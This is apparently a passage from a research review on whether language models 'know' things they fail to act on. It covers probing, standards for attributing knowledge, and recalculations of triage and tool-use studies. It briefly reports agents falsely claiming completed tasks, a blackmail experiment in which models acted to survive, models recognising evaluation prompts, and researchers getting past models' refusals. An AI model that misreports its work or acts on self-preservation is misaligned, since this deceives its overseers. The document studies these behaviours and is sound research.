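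Asking a model beforehand whether it needs a tool can change whether it uses one. In an additional experiment, Cheng and colleagues had models say whether they needed a tool before answering a question. Compared with the usual prompt, this changed Qwen3-8B's use of the calculator on 49% of the arithmetic problems. The correlation between what it said and whether it actually needed the tool was only 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet its actions contradicted its statements in only 2% of cases, probably because the written statement became part of the context. A study that asked first would have shown almost no gap between statement and action, and little about how the model normally behaves.

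Denials are also unreliable. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" although a hint had demonstrably influenced the answer. In three grid world examples, Okcu and colleagues found the opposite mismatch, where the model correctly reported, when asked separately, that a wall blocked a move but still chose that move.

### When the model needs the text to solve the task

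One could reply that this understates the value of chains of thought as evidence in long tasks. A model that can't solve a problem in a single step has to write down intermediate results and reread them, so what it writes must be part of how it reaches the answer.

Some evidence suggests that models may need to write out their reasoning to reach an answer. Han and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of their puzzles when it wrote out its reasoning. A probe applied before the model wrote anything predicted its final answer with 17.8% accuracy, no better than guessing. Llama 3.1 8B got 17.8% right without reasoning, which is also chance, and 51.1% with it. Qwen 2.5 7B also did far better on school mathematics when it could write freely than when it had to pick an option at once. Han and colleagues caution that their probe's failure does not prove that the model needed to write the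 reasoning, since the probe may have missed information that was there.

The reply gives most weight to statements that record a result the model needs later. If an agent writes that a file is in a certain folder and opens it there 50 steps later, it probably relied on that sentence. But a model can delete the logs or send the email without writing that the action is wrong. The blackmail results fit this distinction, since plan sentences affected the outcome more than statements about the model's survival. Long reasoning therefore makes it more plausible that a model had the information it wrote down, but gives much less support to the claim that it judged its own action to be wrong.

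A statement can be false even if later steps rely on it. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a two-week experiment by Shapira and colleagues in which 20 researchers worked with agents that had email, persistent memory and control of their own file systems. In several cases the agents reported that they had completed a task when the system's state showed that they had not. If such a report stays in an agent's memory, the agent's later steps may depend on it completely.

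## Standards for saying that a model knows

Evidence that a model knew something can come from a probe's score, the effect of editing a hidden state, or a sentence in a chain of thought. Whether any of these shows that the model knew it depends on what "know" means. Suppose a model reads an email in which a dinner guest mentions a peanut allergy, and then suggests serving satay with peanut sauce. The table lists six standards for saying that the model knew about the allergy, roughly from lenient to strict.

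| Standard | The model knew about the allergy if |
|---|---|
| Decodable by some probe | Some classifier, however complex, can predict the allergy from the hidden states |
| Decodable by a simple probe under controls | A linear probe can do so, and clearly beats probes on random labels, on the text alone and on an untrained model |
| Readable through the output scores | Asked whether satay is safe, the model scores "no" higher for this guest than for guests without allergies, whatever it answers |
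| Causally used in some behaviour | Changing this information in the hidden states changes something the model writes |
| Available for report and for many tasks | The model can state the allergy and use it in a shopping list, a note to the kitchen or a choice of restaurant |
| A stable disposition to act on it | The model avoids peanuts across different wordings, settings and competing instructions |

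The standards don't form a strict order from weakest to strongest. A model can use information that no linear probe finds, and people act reliably on rules of grammar that they cannot state.

Some critics hold that a language model cannot meet any serious standard for knowing, because it only predicts the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with how the system reaches it. Evolution shaped humans for reproduction, and humans track the truth about many things as a by-product. Training a model to predict text could likewise lead it to represent whether sentences are true.

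### Decodable information

A long tradition in philosophy treats representation as carrying information, as smoke does about fire and a thermometer does about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects this tradition to probing, and notes that if mental representation consists in carrying information, nothing in particular stops language models from representing the world. Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best possible probe, which fits this standard, although they offer it as a way to measure information and not as a definition of knowledge.

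Carrying information is too weak a standard for knowing, because hidden states carry information about practically everything in the prompt. A strong enough probe could tell whether an email contains an even number of commas, even from the hidden states of an untrained model. Smoke also carries information about fire without knowing anything. On the strictest definition of information, which the philosopher Fred Dretske used, a state carries the information that a guest has an allergy only if the guest has one, so the information can never be false.

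Limiting the probe and adding controls excludes the commas in most cases. Villuri and colleagues adopt a standard of this kind explicitly. In their terms, a model knows a property at some layer to the degree that a linear observer can predict the property from the hidden state, and expresses it to the degree that someone can predict the property from the answer. *Conditional probing* (2021) tightens the comparison with fixed word vectors by giving the second probe both the word vectors B and the hidden state R:

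usable information that R adds = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B and R)

Y is the label, and H_V is the uncertainty about Y that remains with the best permitted probe, as in V-information. Anything a probe could already predict from the words alone does not count.

Neuroscientists faced the same question earlier, when they began to train classifiers on patterns of brain activity. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019) reject the inference from successful decoding to what the brain represents, which they call the "decoder's dictum". Decoding shows that information is available to an outside classifier, which may use patterns that the brain does not. One defence of linear classifiers is that they resemble a neuron adding up its inputs, but this shows at most that a later neuron could read the information, not that any does. The same reply applies to linear probes, which find what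 a later layer could read in one step.

Neuroscientists can rarely change a precise pattern of activity in a human brain and observe the effect. Researchers with access to a model's weights can do this in the model as often as they like, so they have less reason to rely on decoding alone.

### The model's own scores

This standard is attractive mainly because the output scores come from the model's own parameters, without an outside classifier trained on labels. If the score for "no" is reliably higher when a guest has an allergy, the model has computed something about allergies and carried it to the last step. Linguists use this standard when they check which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability. Gekhman and colleagues base their external measure of knowledge on it, counting how often a correct answer outscores a wrong one.

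A thermometer that always reads 20 degrees too high still ranks days from cold to warm. Someone who knows about the error can correct for it, but someone who doesn't will dress for the wrong weather. Similarly, users of the model that answered YES to every question never saw any sign of the ranking in its scores.

That is a fair objection to treating the scores as knowledge in the everyday sense. The scores also depend on which answer words the researcher compares, as the prompts with arbitrary answer letters showed. The standard is most useful for checking claims of hidden knowledge, because anything the output scores rank correctly is not hidden from someone who can see them.

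### Information that guides behaviour

Dretske's own answer to the problem of error was that a representation needs a function as well as information. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he argued that an internal state represents a condition when its function is to indicate that condition, and that it can acquire this function when learning gives it control over behaviour because of what it indicates. Such a state misrepresents when it fails to perform its function.

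Dretske also distinguished causes that work through their meaning from causes that don't. A soprano's high note may shatter a glass, but the meaning of the words she sings has nothing to do with it. This distinction is useful for judging interventions on hidden states. Adding a large vector may change a model's answer simply because the vector is large, which would not show that the answer depended on the information a probe had found.

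Harding (2023), in *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing*, turned similar ideas into criteria for language models. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025) and Herrmann and Levinstein, she requires three things of a pattern of activations that represents a property:

- Information: the pattern bears information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
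- Misrepresentation: the pattern could, in principle, get the property wrong.

The third criterion is disputed. *Representation in large language models* leaves it out, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation by themselves explain nothing about success or failure. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for beliefs, because a model that marks sentences as true or false can always mark one wrongly.

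Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for a belief-like representation, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: the representation is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. On its own this is weak, because many other properties coincide with truth in any usable dataset. That is how Azaria and Mitchell's probes could score over 80% on a set of common facts, but only 40% to 60% once it included negated sentences.
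- Coherence: it gives the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and opposite verdicts on a sentence and its negation. Researchers can test this without knowing the answers, since the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd. But features unrelated to the model's beliefs can be coherent too.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works for cities, numbers and people. They call this a pragmatic condition, and cite weak evidence against it in current models.
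- Use: the model relies on the representation, in the way one would expect of a belief, to decide what to write.

For example, a model might be asked whether someone leaving the house in the rain should take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and recommend the umbrella. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that the model uses the representation.

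The best objection to this standard is that use is hard to define for beliefs. For grammar, the expected effect is clear, because changing a noun from plural to singular should change "are" to "is". But a true belief can lead to opposite actions depending on the goal, since it is useful both to a model whose goal is to help and to one whose goal is to deceive. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that nobody has comprehensive tests of use yet. Use can also be very narrow, as when information slightly raises the probability of one word and does nothing else.

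### Information available for report and for many tasks

Gareth Evans, in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), compared a rat that avoids a poisoned food with a man who believes the food is poisonous. The rat's state shows only in its not eating the food, whereas the man can also use his belief to warn a friend, harm an enemy or look for an antidote. Evans concluded that beliefs serve many different projects. On this view, a model that uses information in only one fixed routine is like the rat.

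Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, provide a way to measure this kind of availability. They studied Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they compute how much a small change in a hidden state changes the final hidden states at the same position and at later ones, and average this over 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix J, which they combine with the model's output matrix W:

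word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here h is the hidden state and "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before its last step. The calculation links every token in the vocabulary to a direction in the hidden state. Moving the hidden state along that direction makes the model more likely, across typical contexts, to write that token now or later. Usually about 25 of these directions are active at once, and together they account for less than 10% of the variation in hidden states. Gurnee and colleagues call this part the J-space.

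Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish that never named its language, followed by different tasks. While the model processed the question, they swapped the "Spanish" direction in the J-space for "French" and left the rest of the hidden state unchanged.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
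| Say "hello" in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

Results were similar across eight passages. All six tasks require the language, but only the first four depended on its reportable version. So causal use and availability for report are different standards, even for a single fact in a single prompt.

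In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used passages with lines of a fixed width. When the model only had to continue the text, it broke its lines at about the right place, and no number appeared among the strongest word scores. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't change where it broke the lines. When the model was asked for the width of a line, numbers appeared at 20 positions in the prompt, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently used the width in both cases, but it held the width in a reportable form only when asked for it.

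Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the link between these directions and report is partly built into their method, because they defined the directions by their effect on words. The finding that the model's inferences also depend on them is more informative. To test whether inference depends in this way on any representation of a concept, they split representations of unspoken intermediate reasoning steps into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the part inside changed the model's answer as intended in 61% of 90 trials, compared with 28% for the much larger part outside.

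Availability for many tasks was less complete. In a test of 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swapping one concept for another, such as France for China, changed the answer as intended in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. The method also detects only concepts that a single token can name, so a concept it misses may still be available.

One result closely resembles a knowing-doing gap. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap, and started its reply with the option it had not chosen. The word "BUT" became prominent in the J-space right after that option, far more than when they started the reply with the preferred one. The model still argued for the option it had not chosen in 88% of cases. When they started its reply with a factual error or a choice that made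 no sense for the person described, it argued for it in only 3% of cases.

Gurnee and colleagues describe this as an internal objection that the model does not voice. The signal was in a form that the model could have put into words. But the comparison reads the signal without changing it, so it doesn't show whether the objection would have affected anything else.

This standard can be too strict. Most people would say that speakers know their language, even though they follow rules of grammar they could not explain. A model that wraps its lines correctly but cannot report the line width as a number arguably knows the width in the same sense.

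### A stable disposition

On dispositional accounts, to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and reason as if it were true. This standard suits people who want to know what a model believes mostly so they can predict what it will do. It also means that a single success or failure matters little. A model that suggests satay to a user with a peanut allergy once in 100 differently worded requests probably knows about the allergy and slipped, while one that avoids peanuts in a single test may have been lucky.

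People often have only some of the relevant dispositions. Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *In-Between Believing* (2001) that someone like this may neither quite believe something nor quite fail to believe it. A person slowly forgetting an old roommate's surname may recall it one day and not the next, or recognise it without being able to produce it. We can describe when they get it right, but there is no further fact about whether they still know it.

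A language model may often recognise a right answer that it would not produce, or solve a task in one format and fail in another. In such cases, the best answer to whether the model knows may be a list of the conditions under which it succeeds and fails, which is more useful in practice than a yes or no answer.

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in actual situations. Most English speakers stumble over "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped", but they easily understand "The mouse the cat caught escaped", which uses the same construction once instead of twice. Linguists therefore attribute the difficulty to limited memory rather than ignorance of the grammar.

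A defender of knowing-doing gaps can likewise say that a model has the knowledge but fails to use it. Without independent evidence of a limit on performance, any failure could be explained this way. There is such evidence for the nested sentence, which people understand better with time and paper. A claim about a model needs similar evidence beyond the wrong answer itself. The model that always answered YES meets this standard, because moving its cut-off corrected most of its mistakes.

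Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes how critics also use the distinction to dismiss language models as imitators of usage with no underlying competence. He argues that this may be premature, and that carefully controlled training and causal interventions could help settle what models have learned. This suggests that competence, too, should be established by experiment and not simply attributed to a model after it fails.

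### Why the extremes don't work

To say that a model knows something it fails to act on, we need a standard for knowing that a model can meet while behaving wrongly. The most lenient standard, that some probe can decode the fact from the model's hidden states, is far too easy to meet. The hidden states determine the prompt, and the prompt determines the right answer, so almost every wrong answer to a question about a prompt would count as a failure to act on knowledge. Under this standard, a model could never have the whole text and fail to work something out. Even an untrained model that guessed the wrong number of commas in a prompt would count as knowing the right number.

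Limiting the probe to linear functions helps less than one might expect, because a linear probe can still use any direction at any layer, with whatever cut-off works best, while the model's yes-or-no answer depends on one fixed direction and one fixed cut-off. Villuri and colleagues conclude that concealment is "generic", the ordinary outcome unless training happens to make the answer's direction and cut-off match the probe's.

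In the study of geometric relations, probes on untrained networks scored higher than any trained model's own choices. If decodable information were enough to count as knowledge, untrained networks would know more geometry than trained models show in their choices.

At the other extreme, suppose a model knows about the allergy only if that information determines which dish it suggests. Then a model that suggests satay did not know about the allergy. No experiment could find a model that knew about it but failed to act on it, because the definition excludes that case.

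The always-YES model is a middle case, in which information influences the behaviour without deciding it. Its verdict on each conclusion moved the scores in the right direction, but never far enough to change the answer. When Villuri and colleagues negated the question, the model answered NO 40 times, 32 of them for invalid conclusions. NO was the wrong answer to the negated question in those 32 cases, so the model seems to have responded to the conclusion's validity and missed the negation. But the verdict was evidently able to affect what the model wrote.

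### What a coherent claim requires

The way out is to require that the information drives some behaviour, but not the one that went wrong. Call the fact Z, the failed task D and another task E. To say that a model knew Z and did not act on it in D is then to make three claims that an experiment can check:

- Changing the information about Z in the hidden states changes what the model does in E, in the way that Z would lead one to expect.
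- The same change has no effect on D, or too little to change the outcome.
- A model that did use Z in D would have done better.

Suppose 100 emails mention a peanut allergy, and researchers erase the allergy information from the model's hidden states for each email. If the allergy warning then disappears from the model's note to the kitchen in 60 cases, and the suggested dish changes in 2, the model used the information for notes and hardly at all for dishes. If erasing random directions also removed the warning in 58 cases, the experiment would not show whether the model used the allergy information.

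E has to draw on the same hidden states as D. Asking the model separately whether the guest has an allergy is not enough, because the question may lead it to work out something it had not worked out before. This seems to have happened with the numbers in the line-width experiment. Researchers can avoid this problem by putting the email before the request. In a transformer, a hidden state depends only on its own position and earlier ones, so the email's hidden states are the same whichever request follows. Researchers can edit them once and compare the effects on both tasks. This test does not cover information that the model computes only while reading the request.

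If E is only a tiny shift in one word's probability, the claim that the model knows is true but uninteresting. It comes closer to the ordinary meaning of "know" if E involves reporting the fact or reasoning with it, and closer still if E covers several such tasks. *Representation in large language models* objects that Harding's criterion of use is relative to a task, which it considers best avoided in a general theory of representation. For claims about a gap, this relativity is an advantage. "The model uses the allergy information when it writes to the kitchen but not when it picks a dish" is specific enough to test, and it doesn't require deciding whether the model knows about the allergy in general.

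### Values that a model declines to state

*Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) comes close to this design. Shrivastava and Holtzman asked three open chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters questions about, for example, the average IQ of people in an occupation or the share of them with a criminal record. The models refused 63% of these questions on average. Shrivastava and Holtzman still got a number from the models for most of them, and trained linear probes to predict that number. The probes saw only the hidden state at the end of a neutral sentence, "This document describes" followed by the occupation, country or person.

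In Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the three models, the probes' predictions correlated at about 0.7 with the model's numbers for most questions, and above 0.9 for some. The two smaller models did worse, though correlations of about 0.6 were common. Probes did better on countries and occupations than on political figures and invented names. Shrivastava and Holtzman also trained probes on the models as they were before instruction tuning, when they did not refuse. On many questions these probes predicted the chat models' numbers about as well, so learning to refuse seems to have left much of the information in place.

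They then looked for another behaviour that matched. For each question, they had the models compare 15,000 random pairs, for instance by naming which of two occupations has the higher average IQ. With 939 occupations, each one appears in about 32 comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into one score s per occupation:

P(the model picks A over B) = sigmoid(s_A − s_B)

If A's score is 1.1 higher than B's, the model picks A about 75% of the time. The scores for Gemma 2 9B had a rank correlation above 0.7 with the probes' predictions for IQ and for the percentage of women in an occupation. In the terms used above, D is stating the number and E is making the comparison. Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude that the models actively use the information.

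This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they did not change any hidden states. The probe and the comparisons could agree because both depend on something else, such as the prestige of an occupation. If so, a probe for income might predict the comparisons about IQ almost as well as the IQ probe does.

The two highlighted results also differ in how often the model refused to answer. Gemma 2 9B refused the question about IQ for 80% of occupations but the question about women for only 10%, so the second result mostly concerns numbers that the model gives when asked.

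The comparisons are not ordinary behaviour either, since chat models typically refuse to make them and Shrivastava and Holtzman had to get past those refusals too. They worry that a model might use its estimate of an occupation's IQ, without mentioning it, when a user asks what to study, but they did not test this. Agreement between two answers that a model would normally withhold is weaker evidence than an effect on advice that it gives freely.

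"Know" is also a generous word for what the probes found. Shrivastava and Holtzman do not treat the numbers as true, and many of the quantities are ill-defined. It is safer to say that the models associate a fairly consistent number with each occupation. Developers train chat models to decline such questions, so the models' failure to act on these associations was not a mistake.

A direct test would shift the hidden state for one occupation along the IQ probe's direction. If the model then changed its comparisons about IQ but not those about income, and also changed its advice on what to study, the information would be driving behaviour that users see. Zhao and colleagues did a similar intervention, adding a harmfulness direction that changed the answers to a separate question about harm. However, they added it to harmless requests, and showing that models knew what they were doing when they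 accepted harmful ones would require the same experiment on those requests.

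## Two reported gaps recalculated under different standards

Two applied studies from 2026 report enough counts for a reader to recalculate their gaps. Basu and colleagues tested whether the open model Qwen 2.5 7B flags hazards in messages about patients. Cheng and colleagues tested whether open models call a calculator or a search engine when they need one. Both studies use a linear probe to represent what the model knows and the model's ordinary output to represent what it does.

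### Patient messages: an AUROC minus a hit rate

Three physicians judged that 144 of the 400 messages in the triage set describe a hazard and 256 are harmless. Qwen answered each message freely, as an assistant to a care coordinator, and a program counted the message as flagged if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911", "call your doctor" or "same day". By this count Qwen flagged 65 of the hazards, a sensitivity of 45.1%, and 40 of the harmless messages.

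To measure knowledge, Basu and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all input tokens at each of the 28 layers and trained linear probes to predict the physicians' label. The best probe, at layer 23, had an AUROC of 98.2% on held-out messages. They subtracted 45.1 from 98.2 and reported a gap of 53 points.

The two numbers are not directly comparable because sensitivity depends on a cut-off and AUROC does not. A single system with an AUROC of 98.2% could flag only 45.1% of hazards if its cut-off were very strict, so subtracting one number from the other could give a 53-point gap even when both describe the same system.

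The paper also gives the probe's accuracy, which allows a fairer comparison. At layer 23, the probe classified 385 of the 400 messages correctly. Even if all 15 errors were missed hazards, it would still have flagged 129 of the 144 hazards, or 89.6%. The first row of this table comes from the paper, and the others are calculated from its counts.

| Measure | Probe | Qwen's replies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
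| AUROC minus sensitivity, as published | 98.2% | 45.1% | 53 points |
| Share of hazards flagged | 89.6% to 100% | 45.1% | 44 to 55 points |
| Share of all messages classified correctly | 96.3% | 70.3% | 26 points |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

In the last row, a flagged message scores 1 and any other message scores 0. Many pairs therefore tie, and each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.451 − 0.156) = 0.65. The ties put the replies at a disadvantage compared with the probe, which gives finely graded scores.

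A large difference therefore remains when both quantities are measured in the same unit, although "53 points" does not describe it. In their arithmetic study, Goel and colleagues already use the same metric, AUROC, to score both the probes and the best surface signal, which needs no access to hidden states. They find differences of about 0.30 to 0.41.

Sensitivity alone also hides why a model misses hazards. It may be unable to tell hazards from harmless messages, or it may be reluctant to flag anything. Signal-detection theory separates the two, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply it to decisions about when a model should act. With H as the share of hazards flagged, F as the share of harmless messages flagged, and z as the inverse of the standard normal distribution function:

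d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a positive c means a bias against acting. On one tool-use benchmark, Dong and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly equal balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), although Gemma rarely called the tool and Phi called it on most examples.

For Qwen's triage, H is 0.451 and F is 0.156, so d′ is 0.89 and c is 0.57. Qwen's threshold for flagging messages was high, and it also distinguished hazards from harmless messages poorly. If the assumptions behind these formulas hold, a neutral threshold would raise the share of hazards flagged to about 67% and the share of harmless messages flagged to about 33%. The threshold would therefore explain only part of this gap, although it was the main fault in the model that always answered YES.

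### How the measure of behaviour changes the gap

The program that reads the replies searches for phrases such as "contact your provider", so it misses Qwen's common phrasing "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which Qwen uses because it is addressing a care coordinator. A refined program raises the number of flagged hazards from 65 to 105, or 72.9% of the total. The published subtraction then gives a gap of 25 points instead of 53. If the probe and the model are both measured by the hazards they flag, the gap falls to between 17 and 27 points. Basu and colleagues report the refined figure in their limitations and an appendix, but keep the larger gap in their abstract and conclusion.

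A more generous program can flag more harmless messages as well as more hazards, so any comparison should include both counts. For Steerling-8B, the other model in the study, the refined program flagged 62 hazards instead of 51 and 85 harmless messages instead of 78.

The program's listed phrases may also not suit some hazards. Of the 132 hazards in the physician-written messages, 21 concern privacy. A reply that correctly advised against sharing a patient's record would count as a miss unless it contained one of those phrases.

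*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six frontier models on a widely reported triage benchmark, changing one element of the format at a time. On the four cases behind the benchmark's headline figure, the models recommended care that was not urgent enough in 17% of answers in the original format. The rate was 50% when they read naturalistic text and answered freely, and 21% when they read the same text but had to choose a letter. Every free-text miss was a recommendation to be seen the same day, which the scoring counted as not urgent enough. If a probe's score had stayed fixed, the format alone would have changed the gap between the probe and the models' answers by up to 33 points.

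Basu and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work as their reason for letting Qwen write freely. Free writing avoids the distortions of a forced choice, but a person or program then has to interpret the text, and the two programs they used disagree about 40 of the 144 hazards.

Gaps also look very different when written reasoning is the evidence of knowledge. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on cancer treatment decisions. A program checked whether a model's reasoning mentioned the correct next step and whether its final decision reflected it. The models mentioned the step without choosing it in 3.1% to 9.1% of cases.

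The most cautious models had the largest gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest, which the researchers attribute to its readiness to act, often wrongly. A small gap on this measure therefore doesn't indicate good decisions. The program also seems to count a step as known even if the model considered and rejected it.

### What a probe gains from knowing the source

One physician wrote 200 of the triage messages, and 132 of these (66%) describe hazards. The other 200 are real messages from Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and 12 of them (6%) describe hazards. A probe could therefore score well by detecting differences in style between the two sources.

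Suppose a rule gives every physician-written message a score of 1 and every real message 0. The paper does not calculate this rule's AUROC, but its counts give:

0.5 + 0.5 × (132/144 − 68/256) = 0.83

The rule uses no medical information, but it would flag 91.7% of the hazards and classify 80% of all messages correctly, compared with 70% for Qwen's replies.

The probe's scores by layer raise the same doubt. At layer 0, where the hidden states have passed through at most one attention step, the AUROC is 0.9635. A probe that averages these states over the message can use little more than which words the message contains. Subtracting Qwen's sensitivity from this score gives a gap of 51 points, so nearly all of the published gap exists before the model has done most of its computation. The layer-0 probe classified 382 messages correctly, three fewer than the best probe.

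However, a message's source alone cannot explain the probe's whole score. The 144 hazards and 256 harmless messages form 36,864 pairs, and the best probe, with an AUROC of 0.9816, ranks about 678 of them wrongly. In 8,976 pairs, physicians wrote both messages. Even if every error fell among these, the best probe's AUROC on physician-written messages would be about 0.92. The same calculation for layer 0 gives at least 0.85. For the real messages, the best probe's lower bound is only 0.70, because few of them are hazards.

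The probe therefore picks up something besides the source, but that could still be differences in wording. Basu and colleagues do not report probe results for each source separately or results from a classifier that sees only the text, and either would help settle the question.

Within the physician-written messages, Qwen flagged 47.0% of the hazards and 32.4% of the harmless messages, so its d′ falls from 0.89 to 0.38. Mixing the sources also raises Qwen's overall figure, since it flagged 84 physician-written messages and only 21 real ones. The contrast with the probe's minimum of 0.92 suggests that a trained classifier can easily detect the hazards in these messages, and that Qwen's replies mostly do not reflect them.

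A similar mixture of sources affects research on whether models recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that probes separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in six models (peak AUROC above 0.70). But a prompt's probe score correlated only weakly with how strongly the model's text expressed awareness of being tested (rank correlation below 0.19). A probe can therefore separate two sets of prompts well and still predict little about the model's behaviour on individual prompts.

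### What steering the triage model tested

Basu and colleagues also tried to correct Qwen's misses by steering its hidden states with a sparse autoencoder. They trained the autoencoder on layer 14 and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They set the 20 strongest to their average level in the hazards Qwen had detected, and later to twice that level. At both levels, Qwen still missed the same 79 hazards and detected the same 65.

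They suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But changing random features had no effect either, which could also mean that the edits were too small or never took effect. Since neither edit had an effect, the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

Two other methods added a direction to Qwen's hidden state, calculated as the average hidden state for detected hazards minus the average for missed ones. One, which the paper calls activation patching, added it at layer 22, and the other at layer 23. This table shows how many of the 79 missed hazards Qwen then detected and how many of the 65 detected hazards it then missed.

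| Steering | Strength | Misses corrected | Hits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 22 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Layer 22 | 5 | 16 | 5 |
| Layer 23 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Random direction | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Random direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Layer 23 | 10 | 19 | 4 |

At strength 1, steering did no better than the random direction. At strength 5, steering at layer 23 clearly did better, with a net gain of 10 cases compared with a net loss of 6 for the random direction. The best result came at strength 10 and would raise sensitivity from 45.1% to 55.6%, but the researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at that strength.

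These results cover only the hazards. Without the same figures for the 256 harmless messages, we can't tell whether steering helped Qwen recognise hazards or simply made it recommend urgent care more often. Dong and colleagues found the second effect with tool calls. Steering a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model raised the share of cases in which it called a tool from 37% to 55%, but lowered its accuracy by 3.2 points. Basu and colleagues also don't describe using held-out data to compute their steering direction, so they may have steered the model on the same cases they used to compute it.

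The experiment did not directly test whether Qwen uses the information that the hazard probe found. The steering direction at layer 23 separates detected from missed hazards, and its cosine with the hazard direction, which separates hazards from harmless messages, was only 0.50. To test whether Qwen uses that information, researchers would have to steer along the hazard direction or remove it.

The claim that the model "knows that it knows" depends on the same steering direction, which separated detected from missed hazards with an AUROC of 0.814. The hidden states therefore partly predict which hazards Qwen will flag. But Qwen may find some kinds of hazard easier to detect, and a direction that reflects this difference would predict its replies without representing anything about its own knowledge.

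### When a model needs a tool

Cheng and colleagues define need separately for each model. They run the model on each question ten times without tools, at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the choice of tokens partly random. They count the model as needing the tool for a question if it gets the answer wrong at least once. They then give the model the tool and record whether it makes a call. A mismatch is either an unneeded call or a failure to make a needed one.

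This definition is strict. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time has about a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts, and one failure is enough to label the question as needing a tool. Averaged over four models, the share of arithmetic problems that counted as needing a tool rose from 26.2% to 34.7% when the number of runs increased from five to fifteen.

The mismatch rates were 26.5% to 54.0% on 4,000 arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% on the 817 factual questions of TruthfulQA. The table below breaks down the arithmetic results. The mismatch rates and the last column come from the paper, and the other figures are calculated from its counts. A correlation of 1 would mean that calls, or answers about need, match actual need perfectly.

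| Model | Calls when needed | Calls when not needed | Mismatch | Mismatch if it never called | Correlation of calls with need | Correlation of stated need with need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 75.8% | 44.6% | 41.7% | 14.5% | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 4B | 30.3% | 15.2% | 26.5% | 20.9% | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 14.1% | 38.5% | 40.6% | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.2% | 31.3% | 54.0% | 52.1% | −0.07 | 0.23 |

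In three of the four models, never calling the calculator would have produced fewer mismatches than the model's actual choices. On the factual questions, this was true of all four. The measure treats an unnecessary call the same as a missing one, and 92% of Qwen3 8B's arithmetic mismatches were unnecessary calls. An unnecessary calculator call wastes a little time, but many users would prefer that to the risk of a wrong answer.

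Cheng and colleagues argue that no uniform bias explains the errors, because Qwen3 8B calls tools too often in arithmetic and too rarely on factual questions. Its criterion c fits this pattern, at −0.28 in arithmetic and 0.69 on factual questions. However, Dong and colleagues warn that c depends on each benchmark's mix of examples, so values from two benchmarks are not directly comparable. In arithmetic, d′ is low for every model, from −0.18 for Llama 3.2 3B to 0.84 for Qwen3 8B. The models' calls hardly distinguish the problems that need a tool from those that don't, so changing the threshold would not fix the arithmetic errors.

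### Why the errors fall on the action stage

To locate the failure, Cheng and colleagues divide tool use into cognition (whether the model believes it needs a tool) and execution (whether it calls one). They measure cognition with a linear probe trained to predict the need label from the last token's hidden state in the last layer. If the probe is right and the model's action is wrong, they attribute the error to execution and count it as part of the knowing-doing gap. If both are wrong, they attribute the error to cognition.

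They traced Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B through both stages on both tasks and found that execution errors were by far the largest group in all four cases. They conclude that the bottleneck is turning knowledge into action.

The method makes this result likely regardless of what the model knows. It counts an error as a cognition error only if the probe is also wrong, so there can't be more cognition errors than probe errors. If the model's actions are wrong in 40 of 100 cases and the probe is wrong in 10, at least 30 of the 40 errors must be counted as execution errors. The same would be true if the probe were replaced by a separate program that used no information from the model and judged a problem's difficulty by the number of digits.

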